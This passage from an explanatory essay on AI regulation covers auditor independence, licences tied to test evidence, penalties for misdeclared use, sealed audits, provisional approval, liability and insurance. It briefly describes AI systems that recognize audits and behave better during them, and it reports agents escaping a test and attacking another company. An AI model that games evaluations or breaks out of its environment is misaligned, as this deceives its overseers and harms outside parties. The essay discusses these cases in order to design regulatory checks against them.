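The people best able to audit a developer have often worked for one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its staff came from Anthropic. Former insiders are more likely to know which logs to ask for and which answers sound wrong. But they may also have friends at the company or hope to go back. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that these evaluators may still own shares in their former employer, which they usually can't sell for some time.

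Koivula and Tlaie also cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has a somewhat similar conflict of interest. Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Nothing suggests that Accenture has softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble telling if it did.

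Brundage and colleagues want to keep insiders' expertise but limit their conflicts of interest. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, and that standard contracts stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also suggest a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. California took a first step in September 2026, when its governor signed one law on standards for organizations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

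The results in Gujarat suggest that a government can make auditors more honest without replacing them with outsiders, because the new system used the same kind of auditors as the old one. AI regulators would find random assignment harder, since only a few organizations can assess the most advanced models and some of them already have ties to a developer. Paying auditors from a central fund doesn't require many auditors, so it may be a more realistic first step. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

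A central fund wouldn't give an auditor access, though, and an independent auditor who can read only public documents may learn less than one with a conflict of interest who can read the code. METR's arrangement at Anthropic combines close access with outside funding and the freedom to publish. In November, METR produced a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up developing new models, which NPR said had raised concerns in the field. A developer that controlled publication might have kept those findings private. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end METR's access.

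## How can a regulator keep a proxy tied to harm?

A developer's test scores can fail to reflect harm because the developer games them, or because the test had little to do with harm in the first place. Fees and penalties help with gaming by making a false score cost the developer more than it earns, but an irrelevant test measures the wrong thing even when the developer reports its scores honestly. To deal with irrelevant tests, a regulator has to compare its measures with later injuries and losses, and drop the ones that don't predict them.

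Each tool works only if the regulator, or someone it trusts, can observe certain things.

| Tool | What it does | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-based licence | Limits a developer's earnings according to test results | A fair sample of how the system behaves, and which results count as failures |
| Penalty for false declarations | Charges a company if actual use differs from what it declared | Actual use, sorted by type |
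| Sealed audit | Checks a secret sample of real use | Outcomes of real use, judged independently |
| Trial release | Limits the number of users until results come in | The number of users, and harm during the trial |
| Provisional approval | Accepts a proxy until a deadline for confirming it | Later harm with and without the safeguard |
| Liability alongside regulation | Makes developers pay for harm even if they comply | The harm and who caused it (a job for courts) |
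| Compliance shield | Protects certified developers from some lawsuits | Almost everything that affects harm, since courts no longer check |
| Insurance | Ties the price of cover to expected claims | Claims, and the safety practices of each insured developer |
| Revision after incidents | Replaces measures that gave no warning | Incidents, and the scores developers had beforehand |

### Licences that pay according to evidence

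Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a rule can keep every non-compliant developer out of the market without driving away compliant ones. In their model, the regulator can't look inside an AI system and sees only a sample of its behaviour, such as which questions it answered correctly. A system's evidence distribution is the probability of each result the regulator could see.

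The regulator charges a fee to enter the market and offers a menu of licences. A licence limits how much the developer can earn, and the limit depends on the evidence. The rule works perfectly under two conditions:

- A non-compliant developer can't expect to earn more than the fee from any licence on the menu, so it stays out.
- A compliant developer can expect to earn more than the fee from at least one licence, so it enters.

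Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu is possible if and only if the evidence distributions of non-compliant systems form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a rule has to require a score above 65%, for example, rather than at least 65%. That restriction makes little practical difference, but convexity rules out some common requirements.

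In an invented example, a regulator requires a score above 65% for each of two equally large groups of users. A developer has two models that both fail, so it combines them by tossing a coin to decide which one answers each question.

| | Score for group 1 | Score for group 2 | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | No |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | No |
| Even random mixture | 70% | 70% | Yes |

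Suppose the fee is $15 million and a licence's payment depends on a single result, such as a right answer for someone in group 1. To keep out A and B, the expected payment for each must be at most $15 million. The mixture's result comes from A half the time and B half the time, so its expected payment is the average of theirs, which is also at most $15 million. A licence of this kind therefore can't attract the mixture without also attracting A or B.

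For the converse, Singh and colleagues use a standard theorem from geometry that a flat boundary can separate a closed, convex set from any point outside it. They turn each boundary into a licence that pays more on the compliant side.

This is less of a problem if a licence can depend on many results. With 1,000 questions from each group, the regulator could score each group separately and grant the licence only if both scores were above 67%. The mixture would usually pass, and A and B almost never would. The regulator would still misjudge some systems very close to the 65% floor.

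A regulator could also make the rule stricter by treating every mixture of failing systems as a failure. In the example, a system that scores 100% for the first group and 65% for the second fails, as does one with the reverse scores, and an even mixture of the two scores 82.5% for both groups. A system would therefore need an average above 82.5% across the two groups to pass. A developer whose single model scores 80% for both groups would lose its place in the market, although it complied with the original rule.

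A regulator could also replace the floor for each group with a floor on the average, which satisfies the theorem and would be easier to enforce. But this would protect the lower-scoring group less, because a floor of 70% on the average would admit a model that scored 95% for one group and 50% for the other.

The mixture isn't obviously cheating, since people in both groups do get a right answer 70% of the time. Mixtures are more worrying when one bad answer is enough to do damage. Under the Chinese standard described earlier, a model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. Suppose one model refuses 100% and 7% respectively, and a second refuses 93% and 1%. Both fail, but an even mixture refuses 96.5% and 4%, and passes. A criminal who gets a refusal from the mixture can keep asking until the second model answers. Most checklists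 have this problem, because a system must pass every item to comply, and two systems that fail different items can average out to a pass.

### How large the fee has to be

The simplest licence pays a fixed amount for passing a test. If the fee is C and the most a developer can earn is R, a non-compliant developer's chance of passing must be at most C/R. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the fee was 15 and the most a developer could earn was 250, so the limit would be 6%.

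The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how much a developer would earn by passing. If passing were worth $1 billion and the fee were $15 million, a non-compliant developer with a 6% chance of passing could expect $60 million from each attempt, so it would make sense to keep submitting bad models until one passed. For a developer that could earn $20 billion, even a test with a 1% error rate would need a fee of $200 million to remove this incentive.

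A more gradual licence starts with an allowance equal to the fee and changes it after every test question. If h is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and τ is the required score, each answer multiplies the allowance by

1 + λ(h − τ)

The developer chooses how much to stake on each answer, λ. With a required score of 70% and λ = 0.5, a right answer multiplies the allowance by 1.15 and a wrong one by 0.65. If a model is right 70% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 1, so its developer can't expect to gain. A model that is right 90% of the time averages 1.10, and its allowance would typically grow from 15 to the cap of 250 in about 34 questions. A model that is right 72% of the time also meets the requirement, but its developer would have to stake much less on each answer and would need roughly 3,000 questions to reach the cap.

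Singh and colleagues tried a related licence on two models that sort photographs of land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a standard model often judged the bird by its background. A model trained to avoid this reached the cap, while the standard model never earned back its fee. The test was fairly easy because the regulator had defined the forbidden behaviour using the standard model, and a real regulator wouldn't usually have an example of the failure in advance.

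The approach assumes that developers are rational and care about expected earnings. An overconfident developer might pay the fee for a bad model, and one with patient investors might accept a loss to gain users. The licences don't physically stop anyone from releasing a model. They also depend on how the model behaves in the sample, so a model that recognizes the test and behaves better during it can still earn a good licence.

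### False declarations about use

A system's failure rate depends on what people use it for, which gives a company a reason to describe its users' tasks as easier than they are. Suppose half of a system's work is drafting emails, where it fails 1% of the time, and half is answering medical questions, where it fails 9% of the time. Its overall failure rate is 5%. If the company declares that 90% of the work is emails and the auditor tests the system on that mix, the measured rate will be 1.8%.

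deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes comparing the declaration with actual use and charging a penalty for the difference. The penalty is based on the squared gaps between the declared and actual shares. In the example, these add up to (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² = 0.32. If a certificate is worth $10 million and the penalty is $10 million per unit, the false declaration costs $3.2 million and is worth making. At $50 million per unit it costs $16 million, and honesty pays.

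No finite penalty makes every company completely honest. If a company cuts a small lie to a tenth of its size, the benefit falls about tenfold but the penalty falls a hundredfold, so the benefit of a small enough lie usually exceeds the penalty. A regulator can still limit the damage by raising the penalty. In deVadoss's model, quadrupling it at least halves the upper limit on how much extra failure a certified company can hide.

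deVadoss simulated 500 systems with eight uses each and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The penalty weight in the table is a multiple of the value of a certificate. An unsupported certification is one that goes to a system whose true failure rate is over the limit.

| Penalty weight | Share of cases where honesty was the best choice | Probability of unsupported certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.457 |
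| 1 | 38% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.0116 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.0021 |
| 20 | 91% | 0.0020 |

If every declaration were honest, the probability would still be about 0.002 because the test sometimes makes mistakes. So a weight of 10 removes nearly all of the benefit of lying, and raising it to 20 adds almost nothing.

The penalty as deVadoss writes it includes an extra charge that depends only on how varied the actual use is, so honest companies pay it too. In the email example, an honest company would owe half the penalty weight, or $50 million at a weight of 10, for a certificate worth $10 million. No sensible company would apply, but the simulation doesn't reveal this flaw because it doesn't let companies stay out. The regulator could fix this by refunding the extra charge, without changing the incentive to tell the truth.

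All of these data are synthetic. The penalty is also useless unless someone can see how the model is actually used. Cloud providers and app stores have some of the necessary records, but nobody has them for copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

An auditor who knows the mix of uses can still miss a high failure rate in a small group. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system failed 15% of the time for a group that made up 1% of use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases certified the system 85% of the time. To certify the small group reliably, an auditor would need about 312 cases from that group, or about 31,200 random cases overall. An auditor who could pick out the group's cases in advance would need far fewer cases in total.

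### Sealed audits

A company could declare its uses honestly and still have a system that behaves better when it detects an audit. To prevent this, deVadoss suggests drawing the audit sample from real use. Before the work begins, the auditor secretly chooses which cases to check and publishes a coded record of the choice that nobody can read yet and the auditor can't change later. An independent person judges the outcomes afterwards.

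In the simulation, a system with a true failure rate of 6% faced a limit of 5%. If it recognized every audit case and cut its failures by 60% on them, an ordinary audit certified it 74% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a sealed audit. Sealed audits work for failures that someone can identify from the outcome, such as a wrong refund. They would be much harder to apply when a system's response helps a terrorist and nobody finds out.

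A company that fails a test can also try again with a new version, and each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss simulated series of 24 tests in which some of the systems were exactly at the limit. When the auditor allowed the same 5% error rate each time, at least one of these systems got a false certificate in 23% of the series. Halving the allowed error after each test cut this to 1%, but only 21% of the good systems got certified. A regulator that expects a new model every few months can't be equally strict about avoiding false certificates and avoiding the rejection of good systems.

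### Provisional approval

Even a test that nobody can game may not predict harm. Drug regulators can use an uncertain surrogate while they wait for better evidence. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate, such as tumour size. The company usually has to confirm the drug's benefit in further studies, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the studies don't show one.

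In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had provisionally approved between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the agency had given regular approval to 63%, companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% were still unresolved. Only 43% had been shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had based some of the regular approvals on another surrogate measure.

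Withdrawal can also be slow. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. In a larger trial reported in 2019, it didn't work, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023.

An AI regulator could copy the duty to confirm and avoid some of the delay by making approval expire. It might accept a test of how a chatbot handles suicidal users for 18 months. During that time, the developer would give the new safeguard to a random half of users, and researchers would track what happens to both groups. If the study were late, the approval would lapse without any action by the regulator. deVadoss notes that aircraft certificates work similarly, remaining valid only while the owner does the required maintenance.

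This depends on a regulator seeing much more than it currently can. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list the conditions that make drug approval possible:

- The regulator can identify the product and the company responsible for it.
- It can tell when a company is developing a product, and when it is testing one.
- Researchers know most of the things that could go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often they happen.
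- There are few enough companies to keep track of.

The small number of leading AI developers helps with the last condition, but the other conditions fit AI less well. A drug is a fixed molecule, while an AI developer may change its model every week, and other companies may build that model into products the developer has never seen. Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about which harms to look for.

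Drug companies behave well partly because they will need the same regulator to approve their next product. This incentive may carry over to AI. If a developer that releases several models a year needed approval for each one, it would have the same reason not to get caught hiding a bad result.

### Trial releases

A regulator can also learn about harm by first letting a limited number of people use an AI model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this in an economic model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first chooses whether to allow a full release or limit the number of users. After seeing the results of a limited trial, it either approves the AI model for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it.

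A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes about its model's safety, whereas the effect of a tax on harm depends on those beliefs. Such a tax is the usual remedy in economics when a company doesn't bear all the harm it causes. Taxing harm after it happens doesn't deter a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, because it doesn't expect to pay. The regulator could tax expected harm in advance, but confident developers would then run larger trials than cautious ones at the same tax rate. If the regulator set rates by asking developers what they believed, they would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

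The limit gives the best possible outcome in the model, but only because the regulator shares society's view of the risk. An overly anxious regulator could keep a useful AI model off the market.

A trial also has to be large enough to reveal the harm. If a model leads to one death per million users a year, there is about a 1% chance that a death will occur in a year-long trial with 10,000 users. And it has to be possible to withdraw the model. Guerreiro and colleagues show that when a release is irreversible, the regulator can only allow or forbid it, based on what the regulator already knows. Publishing a model's weights is nearly irreversible.

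Developers sometimes run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

### Using regulation and liability together

Courts can punish a developer for harm that the regulator's measures missed. Shavell's work on combining regulation and liability shows how each can make up for the other's shortcomings.

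In an example with invented numbers, developer X has a fairly safe model but no money to pay damages. Developer Y has a more dangerous model and enough money to pay for any harm. Each unit of care prevents 2 units of harm at X and 6 at Y. For either developer, the total cost of care is half the square of the number of units. The regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous, so it has to set the same standard for both.

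| Policy | X's care | Y's care | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 4, no liability | 4 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Liability only | 0 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Liability and a standard of 2 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Liability and a standard of 4 | 4 | 6 | 44 | 26 | 18 |
| Standard of 2, and no liability for those who comply | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

Liability makes Y take more care than the standard requires, and the standard makes X take some care even though nobody could collect damages from X. The best standard is lower when liability also applies, because the standard no longer has to be strict enough for the more dangerous developer.

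The economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reached a similar conclusion about negligence law in 1990. Companies may take too little care if they can't predict what a court will demand. A safety rule can correct this, and it should be less strict than it would be without negligence law.

An AI regulator therefore doesn't need a perfect proxy if courts can deal with the harms it misses. Drug companies already face both regulators and courts, as Carpenter and Ezell note. The combination is weakest for catastrophes, because no developer is as rich as Y in the example. Guerreiro and colleagues find that limits on liability strengthen the case for acting before harm occurs.

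A safety rule can also make it easier for victims to win lawsuits. Under negligence per se, US courts can treat a company as negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. deVadoss would apply this to a company that kept using a system after its certificate had expired, so the victim wouldn't have to prove what a reasonable company would have done. This use of a proxy is fairly safe, because a court could still find a company with a valid certificate negligent.

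### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes giving developers such an excuse. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verification. Under his proposal:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies to write safety standards.
2. A developer can volunteer to meet one body's standards, and the body audits it every year.
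3. In return, people can't sue the developer under tort law for harm that users cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection doesn't apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can revoke it for breaking the standards.

The protection wouldn't cover the developer's own conduct. If a model escaped from a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, that company could still sue the developer.

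Ball argues that AI is like electricity or the telephone network. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer could never pay for everything people do with a technology as general as intelligence. He also argues that juries with no technical knowledge might set the first safety standards, and that lawyers might sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. He adds that victims receive only about half of what courts award in tort cases, with the rest going to lawyers and other costs.

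The comparison with a phone company is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests, while a phone company can't easily block fraudulent calls. Weil also wants liability to give developers a reason to hold back a dangerous model even after following every best practice, and a shield would weaken that incentive.

In the last row of the table, Y cuts its care from 6 to 2 once compliance protects it, and the net benefit falls from 20 to 12. Raising the standard to 4 would bring the net benefit back to 16. This protection therefore makes sense only if the standard covers most of the care that matters, and regulators don't yet know how to write one that does. Because the scheme is voluntary, it would also appeal most to developers whose models people misuse most often.

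Ball's proposal includes a safeguard against lenient standards. If the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer it certified loses its protection, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a body that certifies careless ones. But a commission might hesitate to revoke a licence over one bad audit when doing so would expose several large companies to lawsuits. AI Frontiers' objection that developers would choose their own referees also applies here.

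He also suggests weaker versions of the shield. It could stop at a fixed amount of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Or compliance could create a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption seems the better choice while the standards are unproven. A compliant developer would defeat most weak claims, but a victim could still show that the standard did not cover an obvious danger.

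Ball expects lawmakers to eventually judge the private bodies by outcomes, for example by counting injuries linked to the developers each one certified. That would connect the standards to harm, but it would also give each body a reason to overlook injuries, so someone else would have to count them.

### Insurance

An insurer has a financial reason to find out whether a proxy works. Suppose it gives a 20% discount to developers with clean audits, and after three years those developers have cost it as much in claims as the others. The discount is losing money, so the insurer will drop it or look for a better measure. A regulator with access to the claims could also learn that clean audits had not meant lower claims. deVadoss suggests that insurers could also demand a valid certificate before they provide cover.

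This works for harms that are common enough to produce claims and small enough to insure. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. This may be because they can't yet price the risk, but it also means they won't collect much evidence about it.

A government could make insurance compulsory, but this would amount to a ban if no insurer offered cover that developers could afford. Ball describes how legal uncertainty in the 1980s left makers of products such as vaccines and aircraft unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. A government could limit the required cover or share the largest losses, but insurers would then have less reason to worry about the worst disasters.

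### Revising measures after incidents

After an incident, a regulator should look up how the developer scored beforehand. This requires a record of each developer's scores that the developer can't change. If the scores were excellent just before a serious failure, the regulator should find out whether the measure missed the cause. For example, a count of hacking tests would have given no warning of the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator might check test environments instead.

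One incident can reveal a gap in a measure, but not how well the measure works overall. Suppose 10 of 12 developers pass a check of their test environments. Three of those 10 later have a breakout, as does one of the two that failed. The rates are 30% and 50%, but with so few developers the difference could easily be due to chance. The regulator would learn more by also counting near misses, provided developers report them consistently.

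A falling number of incidents can also be misleading. deVadoss simulated a system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks. One company kept using it and had about 220 failures. Another monitored the system and handed the work to people when it detected the problem, which cut failures to about 41. But handing over work has drawbacks too, such as longer waits. If each task that people handled counted as 0.15 of a failure, the total loss fell from 220 to 182. If it counted as 0.20, the total loss rose to 229. A regulator that counted only failures would record the same improvement in both cases. For a chatbot that sends distressed users to a crisis line, the regulator would also need to know how long they waited for an answer.

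Changing a measure makes it harder to compare one year with the next. If a regulator introduced a tougher test and the average score fell from 90 to 75, the fall might come from the test or from developers becoming more careless. Running both tests on the same models for a year would show how much of the fall came from the new test.
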